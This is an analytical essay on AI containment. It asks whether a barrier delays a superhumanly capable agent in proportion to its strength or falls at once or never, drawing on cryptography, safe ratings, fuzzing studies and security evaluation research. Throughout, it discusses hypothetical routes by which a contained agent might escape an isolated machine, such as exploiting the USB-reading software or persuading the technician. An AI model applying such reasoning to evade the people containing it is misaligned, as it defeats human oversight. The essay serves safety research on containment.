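# Is Breach Time Against a Superhumanly Capable AI Agent a Meaningful Continuous Quantity?

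## What is breach time, and what do the two views of it claim?

Breach time is the time a given attacker with given resources needs to get past a given barrier, counted from a stated starting point. Security engineers have long used versions of the idea to compare defences. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers want to limit what the AI agents they run can reach. These agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands, writing files and calling other programs. A barrier is anything meant to stop an agent from reaching a resource or taking an action, such as a permission check, an isolated machine, encryption, or a person whose approval the agent needs.

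People who favour such barriers often concede that a much more capable agent would eventually get past them, but argue that the barriers delay it. *Why Isn't AI Containment the Primary AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post, argues explicitly that containment comes in degrees and that even partial containment delays the agent. Partial containment here means restrictions that should hinder or delay an agent but aren't guaranteed to stop it.

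The argument works only if a stronger barrier means a longer delay. On the proportional view, a barrier delays a capable attacker in proportion to the barrier's strength. On the all-or-nothing view, a sufficiently capable agent breaks a barrier either at once or never, so no barrier merely delays it.

### One machine, many breach times

Suppose a laboratory keeps an agent on a machine with no network connection. The agent can run programs there, and a technician checks its results and carries them out on a USB drive. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) define a security breach as an event in which a system's behaviour deviates from its security requirements, and they count bribing and blackmailing staff as possible attacks. By that standard, the agent breaches the barrier when it gets data or code to an outside machine without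 approval. It might exploit a flaw in the software that reads the drive or talk the technician into plugging in a cable.

Breach time depends on the attacker as well as the machine. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) estimated how long an attacker would need to compromise one component of an industrial control system. An attacker who already has an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) needs 8 hours on average. If the flaw is public but the attacker has no exploit, each attempt takes 5.8 days. If the attacker must find a new flaw or wait for one, their formula gives about 21 days for an expert and 193 days for a novice. The inputs are rough, and by their own account they chose the 8 hours "somewhat arbitrarily", but the estimates for the same component still range from one working day to about half a year.

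Breach time depends just as much on when the clock starts. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), a set of rules for rating attacks on chip cards, separates the work of identifying an attack from the work of exploiting it later, when a script may already be on the internet. Littlewood and colleagues point out that attackers can also learn off-line or practise on a different system. An agent might have studied the isolation software during training. The same breach could then take seconds measured from the agent's first attempt, or months measured from its first encounter with the software. Some breaches therefore appear instant only because the clock started late. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) avoids this by counting all preparatory work in an attacker's time horizon.

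### Four units that come apart

Clock time is an awkward measure of security because a machine that nobody attacks stays unbroken indefinitely. Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's effort instead, which combines money, elapsed time, skill and experience. An attacker paying a bribe, for instance, expends all of that effort in an instant. Estimating breach time in days then requires knowing how the chance of a breach grows with effort and how fast the attacker expends effort.

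For a human team, the two rise roughly together, since another week of work costs another week of wages. They can diverge widely for an AI, and researchers use at least four units.

Defenders have to respond in clock time. An agent's clock time depends partly on how fast the hardware generates tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one after another. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop computers, therefore reports both measured times and an estimate in which every model generates 100 tokens a second. Human-expert time, the time a skilled person would need for the same job, does not change with the hardware. It gives a scale of difficulty but does not directly predict how long an agent will take.

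Computation is a third unit, and it can rank agents differently than time does. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of agents on AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66 minutes a task and GPT-5.5 averaged 70, but Gemini used 6.0 million tokens a task, nearly twice GPT-5.5's 3.2 million. Money is a fourth unit, and it puts different kinds of resource on a common scale. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a hacking challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model's spending on tokens stayed within that budget.

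A barrier that doubles the cost of an attack does not necessarily delay it, because an attacker who can rent twice the hardware may pay double and finish on the same day.

### Survival function and hazard rate

Nobody knows a breach time in advance, so it makes sense to describe it with probabilities. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the barrier is still unbroken at time t. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the breach happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet.

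Two imaginary isolated machines, the steady machine and the split machine, each hold an agent. On the steady machine, an agent that is still inside has a 10% chance of getting out each day. On the split machine, the agent has a 52% chance of getting out within the first hour, and if it is still inside after that hour, it never gets out.

| Time since the start | S(t), steady machine | S(t), split machine |
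|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 48% |
| 7 days | 48% | 48% |
| 30 days | 4% | 48% |
| 1 year | practically 0% | 48% |

An inspector who looked only on day seven could not tell the machines apart. But the steady machine has an average breach time of ten days, while the split machine has no finite average because it has an almost 50% chance of never being breached. The steady machine's hazard rate is constant, and the split machine's is very high for an hour and then zero.

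Let T be the breach time and f(t) its probability density. The probability that the barrier survives past time t is S(t) = P(T > t), and the hazard rate is h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Integrating the hazard rate from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)). If H(t) grows without limit, S(t) goes to zero and the barrier is certain to fall eventually. If H(t) levels off, some chance of permanent survival remains. For the split machine, H(t) levels off at about 0.73, so the chance of permanent survival is exp(−0.73), or about 48%, as shown in the table.

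Standard methods can assume that every system eventually gets hacked. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), which applies the statistics of patient survival to hacked systems, does so by adopting the usual condition that total hazard is infinite. Littlewood and colleagues leave the question open, noting that the chance of a breach may stay below one even with unlimited effort. They think an attacker could plausibly believe this about her target.

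They also give reasons for the hazard rate to move in either direction. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the rate as the good ideas run out, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. The curve also depends on what the person drawing it knows. An owner who does not know whether the split machine has a flaw has good reason to say 48%, whereas an observer who knew everything about the machine and the agent could already say what the outcome will be.

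### What "continuous" might mean

Someone who calls breach time a meaningful continuous quantity may be making as many as three claims. People who accept the weakest sometimes argue as if they had established the strongest.

The weakest claim is that breach time can take many values, such as an hour, nine days or four years. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how likely each value is. If the split machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at some moment between the first hour and the end of the first year, its breach time can take any value in that interval, but the machine still almost always falls at once or never.

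A stronger claim is that the probability is spread over intermediate breach times, with no large concentrations at zero and infinity. Practitioners have had to allow for at least one of these concentrations. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, describe a general rating method that gives an attack 1 point for elapsed time under a week and 19 points for more than six months. The method also has a separate rating, "Not practical", for attacks that nobody could complete in useful time.

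The strongest claim is that breach time is proportional to the barrier's strength, so doubling the strength doubles the time. Breach time can have a smooth distribution without this being true. In the control-system case that McQueen and colleagues modelled, security upgrades removed 86% of the known flaws. However, the easiest route for an attacker ran through a component that lost only 42% of its flaws, and the expected time to break that component rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. Every curve in their model is spread out over time, but breach time still isn't proportional to strength, at least if one measures strength by counting flaws.

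The claim that breach time is proportional to barrier strength is informative only if strength can be measured independently of breach time, such as by the number of possible keys or of independent approvals. If "stronger" just means "takes longer to break", the claim is true by definition and useless for planning.

A continuous model also doesn't show that what it models is continuous. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) revises the McQueen model so that every part, including the attacker's skill, varies continuously. The modellers introduced this continuity, although it may well improve the predictions.

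### Faster, more numerous, or better at ideas

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises as a mind that does what a human does but faster, a collection of many minds, and a mind that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Each would affect breach time differently.

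An agent that thinks faster spends less time thinking, but it still has to wait for other things to happen. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research project that took an agent about ten weeks. The agent spent roughly 90% of that time queueing for computers or training models, so one that thought ten times as fast would still have needed a little over nine weeks. If the only way out of the isolated machine is the USB drive, and the technician comes on Mondays, even a fast agent has to wait until Monday.

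More copies of the AI help when they can divide the work. In the simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues consider, attackers succeed independently and only their total effort counts, so a hundred copies working for an hour are as good as one copy working for a hundred hours. They call this model very naive, partly because different attackers may draw on the same few ideas. Copies of a single AI model would presumably overlap even more than human attackers do. The isolated machine also has limited hardware to run them on.

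Some attackers invent attacks that neither they nor the owner could have imagined at the start. Such an attack opens a route that weaker attackers did not have, so a barrier that would have stopped weaker attackers forever may fall in a minute.

Making agents faster or more numerous mostly rescales breach times, which fits the proportional view. But new ideas can change a barrier's breach time from never to immediate, with no intermediate values. Much of the disagreement between the two views arises because people have different kinds of superhuman agent in mind.

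### Both views at full strength

A careful supporter of the proportional view holds the attacker fixed and measures a barrier by the least work needed to get through it. On this view, breach time rises in proportion to that work, for a superhuman agent as for a human one, because greater capability divides all breach times by a similar factor. If better isolation would hold a human team for 60 days instead of 30, it would hold an agent a thousand times faster for about 86 minutes instead of 43. Vermeer and Heitzenrater express the hope behind the view in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, where they write that defences make even a superintelligence use more time, computation or energy. The survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) adds that a longer attack gives defenders more chances to detect it before it reaches its target.

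Even if proportionality is exactly right, the 43 extra minutes may be almost useless. They help only if the defenders can notice the attempt and act within the time available, called their response deadline.

Supporters of the all-or-nothing view assume that a barrier either has a way through that this attacker could find and use, or has none. On this view, human attackers take weeks because they search slowly, and search time shrinks towards zero as capability grows. A sufficiently capable agent therefore gets through almost immediately or not at all, however long it has. Supporters can accept that a breach takes some time by defining "at once" as sooner than the response deadline and "never" as later than any date the defender cares about. S(t) then drops early and stays flat, as in the right-hand column of the table, and a stronger barrier raises the flat part without lengthening any delay.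 The premise has some support, because a single flaw can undo a whole software defence.

The all-or-nothing view is compatible with some barriers holding forever, so it is not simply pessimism about containment. The essay *Option control* says that discussion of AI alignment often makes the more pessimistic assumption that nobody could realistically restrict a superintelligence's options.

It would be evidence against the proportional view if experimenters strengthened a barrier by a known amount and a capable agent's breach times did not lengthen, or jumped straight from minutes to no breach at all. The all-or-nothing view would be less plausible if breaches kept occurring throughout a long trial, and more capable agents breached earlier overall but still often took intermediate lengths of time. For this second test, experimenters would need to choose a measure of capability beforehand.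 Otherwise, a supporter of the view could dismiss any agent that took three weeks as not "sufficiently capable".

The trial also has to be long enough. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, allows 150 steps for attacks on web applications, 500 for attacks deeper inside a network, and two hours for any task. A barrier that is still intact after two hours may be slow or impossible to break. On the steady machine, the barrier would survive a two-hour test more than 99 times in 100, although it is almost certain to fall within two months.

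## When does a stronger barrier cost an attacker proportionally more time?

Safes are the most familiar barrier that people rate in minutes, and the ratings come from tests of an hour or less. The burglary standard of UL (2009), an American product-testing organisation, has classes such as TL-15, TL-30, TRTL-30 and TXTL-60X6. The number after the hyphen is the length of the test in minutes. The letters before it show what the testers may use: TL means tools, TR adds torches and TX adds explosives. X6 means that the testers attack the body of the safe as well as its door and front.

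The test is deliberately hard to pass. According to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. A TL-30 label means that after 30 minutes of tool time, the testers had neither opened the door nor cut a six-square-inch hole through it.

A jeweller can plan with that figure because thirty minutes of tool time takes at least thirty minutes of real time. If an alarm goes off when the drilling starts and guards arrive within 20 minutes, a burglar with the testers' tools and skills should not get through a TL-30 safe in time, though he might get through a TL-15. This is the same argument made for partial containment, and it works here.

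But the figure applies only to the tools on the list. The TL-30 test doesn't include torches, so the label gives no torch time, which is why torches have their own classes. Even the step from TL-15 to TL-30 isn't a simple doubling, because TL-30 testers can also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The rating is also a minimum, so a TL-30 safe might fail in minute 31 or last all day.

In his slides *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, Bellovin (2006) takes the same kind of number from building codes. A timber-framed wall with 3.5 inches of insulation has a fire rating of one hour, and one with deeper studs and 5.5 inches of insulation is rated for two hours. Builders can rely on these ratings because fire acts on a wall in much the same way every time. Bellovin wanted an equivalent for software and reluctantly concluded that nobody has one.

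### Work instead of minutes

A rating in minutes combines how much work a barrier requires with how fast the attacker works. Cryptographers separated the two early. Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a cipher's work characteristic as the average work, such as in man-hours, that an enemy needs to find the key from a given number of intercepted letters. More intercepted text makes the job easier, up to a point. A good cipher keeps the work high for as many letters as anyone will send with one key. By "high" Shannon meant enough work to prevent a solution or to delay it past a deadline, the point at which the information is obsolete.

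He also insisted that the relevant quantity is the minimum work over all methods. Checking that the standard methods fail isn't enough, since the enemy will use whichever method takes the least work.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied a similar idea to computers in 1975, crediting it to analysts of physical security. The work factor is the effort needed to get round a mechanism, which the designer compares with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

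An eight-letter password takes the typist about 33,000 years and the computer 2.4 days. The longer password multiplies both times by the same factor, as the proportional view predicts, even though the computer works five million times as fast as the typist. Saltzer and Schroeder warned, however, that many protection mechanisms have no calculable work factor.

### Searching for a key

The clearest case is a random encryption key that an attacker can find only by trying the possibilities in turn. The maximum breach time is then the number of possible keys divided by the guessing rate. An 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible values, so an attacker making 10¹² guesses a second needs about 38,000 years to try them all.

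| Possible keys | All keys at 10¹² guesses a second | All keys at 10¹⁸ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 7 months | 18 seconds |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38,000 years | 2 weeks |
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 billion billion years | 11 trillion years |

The right key is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the average breach time is half the figure in the table, and S(t) falls in a straight line from one to zero. Breach time here is continuous in every relevant sense, since it can take many values, the probability is spread evenly over them, and doubling the number of keys doubles the time.

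Yet the results alone would often look all-or-nothing. Suppose a defender regards anything under an hour as "at once" and anything over ten years as "never". Ten years is about 88,000 times as long as an hour, or a little over 16 doublings, and each extra bit of key length doubles the search time. At 10¹² guesses a second, a full search takes between an hour and ten years only for keys of 52 to 68 bits. If the attacker becomes a million times faster, that range moves to 72 to 88 bits, entirely above the old one.

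At 128 bits, neither attacker will in practice find the key. Even the faster one has only about one chance in a trillion of finding it within ten years. So a barrier that holds against a vastly more capable agent, or that fails immediately, is no evidence against proportionality. The range of strengths that produce intermediate delays may be too narrow for a barrier to be within it by chance.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to test keys one by one. Shannon showed how much this matters, using a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The cipher has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. A machine testing one key every microsecond would take about six trillion years on average to find the right one (Shannon got three trillion because he used too low a value of 26!). But if each test could rule out half of the remaining keys, the same machine would need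 only about 88 tests, which would take 88 microseconds.

Real codebreakers can rule out most keys without trying each one. A clerk with a pencil can count the letters in a 200-letter message in a few minutes. Sorting the letters into four groups by frequency then leaves about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ possible keys, which cuts the average search from trillions of years to three years. A shortcut also changes how much a stronger key slows the attacker. Doubling the key's length in bits squares the number of possible keys, but if every test halves the possibilities, the number of tests only doubles, from 88 to 176.

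### Scoring an attack in points

Attacking most barriers involves more than guessing a key. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, accounts for this with a score called attack potential. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, then add them up. A higher total means a harder attack. The GlobalPlatform slides describe this general method.

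The score puts time and skill on one scale. In the standard's evaluation manual, an attack that takes an expert up to a month gets 6 points for expertise and 4 for time. An attack that takes a layman up to three months gets 0 for expertise and 10 for time, so both total 10 and count as equally hard.

A hypothetical attack on the laboratory's isolated machine exploits a flaw in the software that reads the USB drive. An expert could develop it in two months, given documents that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, up to a month of access to the machine, and specialised test equipment.

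| Factor | Requirement | Points for a human expert | Points if expertise is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months, or under a day if expertise is unlimited | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted documents | 3 | 3 |
| Access | Up to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | 11 |

The human attack falls in the manual's High band, which runs from 20 to 24 points. The 6 points for skill don't apply to an attacker with unlimited expertise. Most of the 7 points for time probably don't either, because the two months were an estimate of how long an expert would need to think and experiment. If the work takes less than a day, the score falls to 11, two bands lower. An agent that could reconstruct the restricted documents by studying the software would lower the score by another 3.

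The remaining factors are access and equipment. These may still take significant time to get, and a cleverer attacker doesn't necessarily get them sooner. But a laboratory can't use the score to estimate that time, because evaluators calibrated it on human attackers. Its highest level of expertise, worth 8 points, is a team of several human experts.

### Students attacking a real system

Attack-potential scores are expert judgements. In the 1990s, researchers in Gothenburg and London tried to measure attackers directly. Littlewood and colleagues had proposed treating a security breach like an equipment failure, so that an owner could state how often breaches occur or how likely a system is to complete a mission of a given length without one. Estimating either requires data on people breaking into systems.

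Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, reported a pilot experiment based on the premise that complete security usually can't be guaranteed. In a 1995 chapter, Littlewood and colleagues used two experiments to investigate how to measure attackers' effort and their reward from a breach. Both are hard to measure. Hours at the keyboard are easy to log but leave out what an attacker already knew, and a breach that gives access to one harmless file should not count the same as one that gives control of the system.

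In *Security intrusion process* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson then proposed a model of how attackers behave. They invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system, recorded the students' activities continuously, and divided the process into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding their way around, and a breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they try known methods. In the innovative attack phase, they have to come up with new ones.

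*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) found that the times between breaches during the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which means the hazard rate was constant, like the steady machine's. A student who had tried for ten hours since the last breach was no more likely to achieve another in the next hour than a student who had just started.

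This is probably the best support for the proportional view from human data. If the breaches are interchangeable, as the model assumes for this phase, removing half of the openings halves the hazard rate and doubles the average wait. But the experimenters didn't test this prediction by strengthening the system and repeating the trial. McQueen and colleagues' model of control systems shows that the prediction can fail if an attacker has one easy route that the repairs hardly affect.

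The students also kept attacking after their first breach, so the intervals between their breaches measure how fast people find successive openings in a system that has many. A laboratory that wants to contain an agent cares about the first breach, and its barrier may have only one opening or none.

It's also doubtful how much of the pattern would carry over to a superhuman agent. The agent could go through the learning phase before timing begins. In the standard phase it would be working through known attacks, which software can do quickly. The students are a poor guide to the innovative phase, because a superhuman agent would be better than they were at inventing attacks.

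### More machines, the same flaws

Fuzzing shows in more detail how effort leads to breaches. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly varied inputs until it crashes, which often exposes a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. On a standard set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose as many vulnerabilities as 512 machines would expose in under a minute.

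The apparent perfect proportionality largely follows from how Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines. They divided the recorded times, assuming that all machines share every discovery immediately. In a smaller test, they actually ran 32 fuzzers in parallel. Without shared discoveries, these did little better than fuzzers that don't use what earlier inputs revealed.

Finding additional flaws takes far more machines than finding the same flaws faster. In Böhme and Falk's experiments, finding each further flaw in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. They imagine that Google no longer finds anything new in a month with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

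This is because flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. If each input has a probability p of triggering a flaw, the chance of finding it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/p inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, a flaw with p = 10⁻⁹ takes on average about 12 days to find on one machine and 33 minutes on 512. A flaw a thousand times rarer takes 32 years on one machine and 23 days on 512. The proportional rule holds for each flaw, but p varies by many orders of magnitude between flaws. In the experiments, the fuzzer running on a single machine found one vulnerability in under 20 seconds in all 20 runs, while two others never turned up in six-hour runs. If the fuzzer cannot generate the triggering input at all, p is zero and adding machines will not help.

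Böhme and Falk's model also gives defenders a reason to expect their own testing to increase an attacker's work proportionally. Suppose a defender runs n inputs and fixes every flaw they expose, and an attacker then runs m inputs with the same fuzzer. A flaw that each input exposes with probability p escapes the defender with probability of about exp(−pn), and the attacker then finds it with probability 1 − exp(−pm). If the values of p are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, as they are in Böhme and Falk's simulations, the expected number of flaws the attacker finds is proportional to log(1 + m/n). This depends only on the ratio of m to n, so if the defender tests twice as much, the attacker must also test twice as much to expect to find the same number of flaws.

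This may be the best argument for the proportional view in software, but it assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer. Security researchers whom Böhme and Falk consulted pointed out that better methods can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's input format can reach more of the code with a fraction of the computation. Böhme and Falk agree that progress requires smarter fuzzers, not just more machines. If an attacker's method raises p for some flaw from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, the expected wait on one machine drops from 32 years to 100 seconds. The owner could not have foreseen this drop from years of testing with the old method.

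### What proportionality requires

A barrier delays an attacker in proportion to its strength only if there is no shortcut past the work. Shannon suggested two ways for a cipher designer to gain confidence that there is none. The designer can describe the possible methods of attack generally enough to cover whatever the enemy might try, and build the cipher to resist them all. Or the designer can build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. Later codebreakers with new ideas have shown that neither approach gives certainty.

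Several barriers in a row can also make delay grow with strength if the attacker has to breach each one separately. Even Bellovin, who is sceptical of security metrics, allows that the strength of layered defences may be linear in the number of layers. He regards that as the best case and considers each software layer very weak, so the total delay could still be short, such as ten minutes for ten layers that take a minute each.

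The attacker's method must also stay fixed. The safe rating applies to a list of tools, the key search result to trial and error, and the fuzzing result to one fuzzer. Defenders can draw up a realistic list for a known type of human burglar, but a superhuman agent may use methods nobody has thought of. Proportionality could still hold for the methods defenders know, with each improvement doubling the time those methods need, while the agent's actual breach time does not change.

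Finally, the attacker must not be able to do the work in advance. Suppose an agent has already done 60 days' worth of work studying its isolation software. A barrier that takes 60 days of work to break then doesn't delay the agent at all. Making the barrier 10% stronger adds six days of delay, and doubling its strength adds 60. The delay is the work remaining when timing starts, which isn't proportional to the total work required.

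Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design is a partial remedy. They advise designers to assume that attackers know the mechanism and to rely on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. A laboratory can also replace a key with a new random one, so that the attacker has to restart the search. Even an agent that had studied the isolation software for months during training could not have started searching for the new key before the laboratory generated it.

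## Why might a barrier fall at once or never?

An attacker who searches for a key makes progress with every wrong guess, because fewer keys remain. Against many software barriers, repeated attempts bring no such progress. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple barrier that keeps a program inside its own part of a computer's memory. For each program, the processor stores the lowest address it may use and the number of addresses it may use from there. If a program has 1,000 addresses starting at 5,000 and tries to use address 7,000, the hardware blocks it. The program can try every address in the machine, any number of times, and still read nothing outside its own range.

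Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many mechanisms have no calculable work factor. Defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible, so an attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail by accident or look for a mistake in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long such a wait or search would take.

The all-or-nothing view turns this exception into a general argument about barriers made of logic, such as permission checks:

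1. The barrier follows fixed rules, so an attempt that fails once will fail every time under the same conditions. Repeated attempts don't wear it down as drilling wears down a safe door.
2. Either some sequence of actions open to the agent leads past the barrier, or none does. In the first case, the barrier has a usable flaw.
3. If it has no usable flaw, no amount of effort gets the agent through.
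4. If it has one, the breach time is the time the agent needs to find the flaw plus the time it needs to use it, which is usually short.
5. A sufficiently capable agent knows the flaw already or finds it almost immediately.

The argument up to the search is close to true by definition, once we settle which actions the agent can take. Using a flaw can be slow in special cases, such as when the agent has to wait for the technician's Monday visit. But the claim that a capable agent finds any flaw almost immediately doesn't follow from the logic of barriers and needs separate support.

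### Why "never" is hard to establish

An unsuccessful search for flaws doesn't prove that a barrier has none. Karger and Schell (1974) made this point in *Multics Security Evaluation* about teams of experts who test a system by attacking it. They had run such a test on Multics, a time-sharing operating system that the US Air Force was considering for a computer that would hold both secret and top-secret material.

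The evaluators of Multics could not certify it as secure. They still judged its design significantly better than that of other systems of the time, and thought it good enough for secret and top-secret work in a "benign environment" with restricted access. So they were willing to rely on a barrier with known flaws if the people with access were unlikely to attack it.

Showing that a barrier has no flaw requires a proof that it is correct. Karger and Schell took up an Air Force panel's idea of a reference monitor, a combination of hardware and software that checks every access to data. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for someone to prove that it works. They thought the operating systems of their day were too large and complex for anyone to even begin such a proof.

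A proof also covers only the barrier that someone has described. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the whole system. Even if the memory check on the laboratory's isolated machine were perfect, the technician could still plug in the wrong cable. In *Measuring Security*, Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans describe the more modest goal of classifying defences by the policies they can enforce and the kinds of attack they can stop, though a barrier that never falls to those kinds of attack may still fall to another.

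### Bellovin's brittleness argument

Bellovin calls software brittle because a single bug can break it completely. He takes as axioms that all software has bugs and that anything that can go wrong will, and he infers that some bugs in security software will be critical to security. Even the most carefully audited program may therefore contain a hole that nobody suspects and that an attacker can exploit very rapidly. His examples are all security software, including ssh, a program for secure remote login.

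The axiom that all software has bugs is probably too strong for very small programs, which is why Karger and Schell wanted a monitor small enough to prove correct. But the axiom is hard to dispute for anything the size of an operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder report that attack exercises on many general-purpose systems all succeeded.

Bellovin adds that nobody can measure how much effort a clever enemy would need to find such a hole, so he thinks software can't have anything like a wall's fire rating without a major change in technology.

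This is a weaker conclusion than "at once or never". A search may still take 20 minutes or seven months even if nobody can measure how long it will take, and strengthening the program may still lengthen it. Bellovin's argument also conflicts with the "never" half of the all-or-nothing view, because if all security software has critical bugs, no software barrier lasts forever against an attacker who keeps looking. His argument supports "at once", while Saltzer and Schroeder's memory check supports "never". A supporter of the all-or-nothing view needs both arguments and an explanation of which barriers belong in which group.

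According to USENIX, an association of computing researchers, Andrew Jaquith disputed Bellovin's view that measurement was hopeless and argued at the MetriCon 1.0 workshop that people should simply start measuring something. He considered a good metric to be a number with a unit that people can gather cheaply and consistently in a specific context. But he conceded that measurement without a model would not be enough in the end. A count of last year's breaches meets his criteria but does not predict how long a barrier will hold against an agent that attacks differently.

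### What extra layers add

The usual answer to a brittle defence is to put several in a row. Bellovin expects at best a linear gain from this. Once an attacker gets through a layer, it no longer hinders them, so the small efforts needed for each layer only add up. He would like a way to combine defences so that the efforts multiply.

Suppose an attacker must open several locks with ten settings each, and each try takes an hour. If each lock opens as soon as he finds its setting, he can work on one at a time, and two locks take him at most 20 hours. If neither lock opens until both settings are right, he may have to try all 100 combinations, which takes 100 hours. With five locks, the maximum is 50 hours in the first case and 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, in the second.

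Designers can make the difficulties of separate barriers multiply by using secrets. Two four-letter passwords are as hard to guess as one eight-letter password if the computer checks them together and doesn't reveal which was wrong. But this works only against guessing, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the program that checks them may need neither password. Multiplication also doesn't help if the attacker already knows how to get past each barrier, because he then needs only one try for each.

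On the all-or-nothing view, extra layers don't delay an attacker, but they may raise the chance that the attacker never gets through. If each of three independent layers has a 20% chance of having no usable flaw, the chance that all three have flaws is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance that at least one holds is about 49%. If the layers depend on a common component and the only possible flaw is in that component, either all of them have the flaw or none do, and the chance remains 20%.

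| Layers | Hours, one lock after another | Hours, all locks at once | Chance that a layer holds, independent flaws | Chance that a layer holds, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 49% | 20% |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | 67% | 20% |

A designer who accepts the all-or-nothing view should therefore care more about how different the layers are than about how hard each one is to breach. Two principles recommended by Saltzer and Schroeder fit this view. One is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, since each is a possible path for information. The other is to require two keys where feasible, held by different people, organisations or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the barrier.

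An extra layer can also weaken the defence. Bellovin points out that nobody has a science of combining security mechanisms, and that mechanisms which don't fit together may interfere with each other. If adding a third independent layer has a 30% chance of opening a way round all three, the chance of holding drops from 49% to about 34% (0.7 × 49%), which is lower than the 36% for two layers.

### Attacks that exist before anyone knows them

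Shannon defined a cipher's strength as the minimum work needed to break it by any method, so the strength depends on which methods count. If every possible program counts, the minimum may be tiny even for a barrier that no human can break.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) uses hash functions to explain why a barrier might fall at once or never. A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as 160 bits. There are more possible inputs than fingerprints, so at least two different inputs must share a fingerprint. Such a pair is called a collision, and many security systems rely on nobody being able to find one. Yet a program that prints a collision must exist. With a 160-bit fingerprint, there is always a colliding pair in which neither input is longer than 160 bits. The program need only print at most 40 bytes, which takes practically no time.

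Nobody can write this program without knowing the pair. So when cryptographers call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that people don't know an efficient way to find a collision. Since printing a collision is easy, Rogaway bases security on people's inability to find one. He proves theorems by giving an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision, so the protocol is safe as long as nobody can find one.

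The same is true of a simple password, since for every password some program types it correctly on the first attempt. A breach time is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the attacker knows at the start.

Rogaway's argument gives the all-or-nothing view some support, because what humans have found is weak evidence of what a superhuman agent might know. But even if a short attack exists, a capable agent may not find it quickly. The agent still has to pick it out from an enormous number of programs that fail, and the argument doesn't imply that intelligence makes this easy.

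### Work done in advance

Replacing a key forces the attacker to start a new search, but some preparation can work for every key. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) analyses an extreme example. P-256 is a standard elliptic curve, used to create a public key and a related secret key. The usual attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the secret key. But an attacker could use about 2¹⁷⁰ steps to prepare a table for the curve before the victim chooses a key. Each run of the attack would then take only about 2⁸⁶ steps and have a considerable chance of success.

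At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2¹²⁸ steps take about 11 trillion years, while 2⁸⁶ steps take about two and a half years. If breach time is measured from when the victim creates the key, preparation has turned a barrier that practically never falls into one that might fall within a few years.

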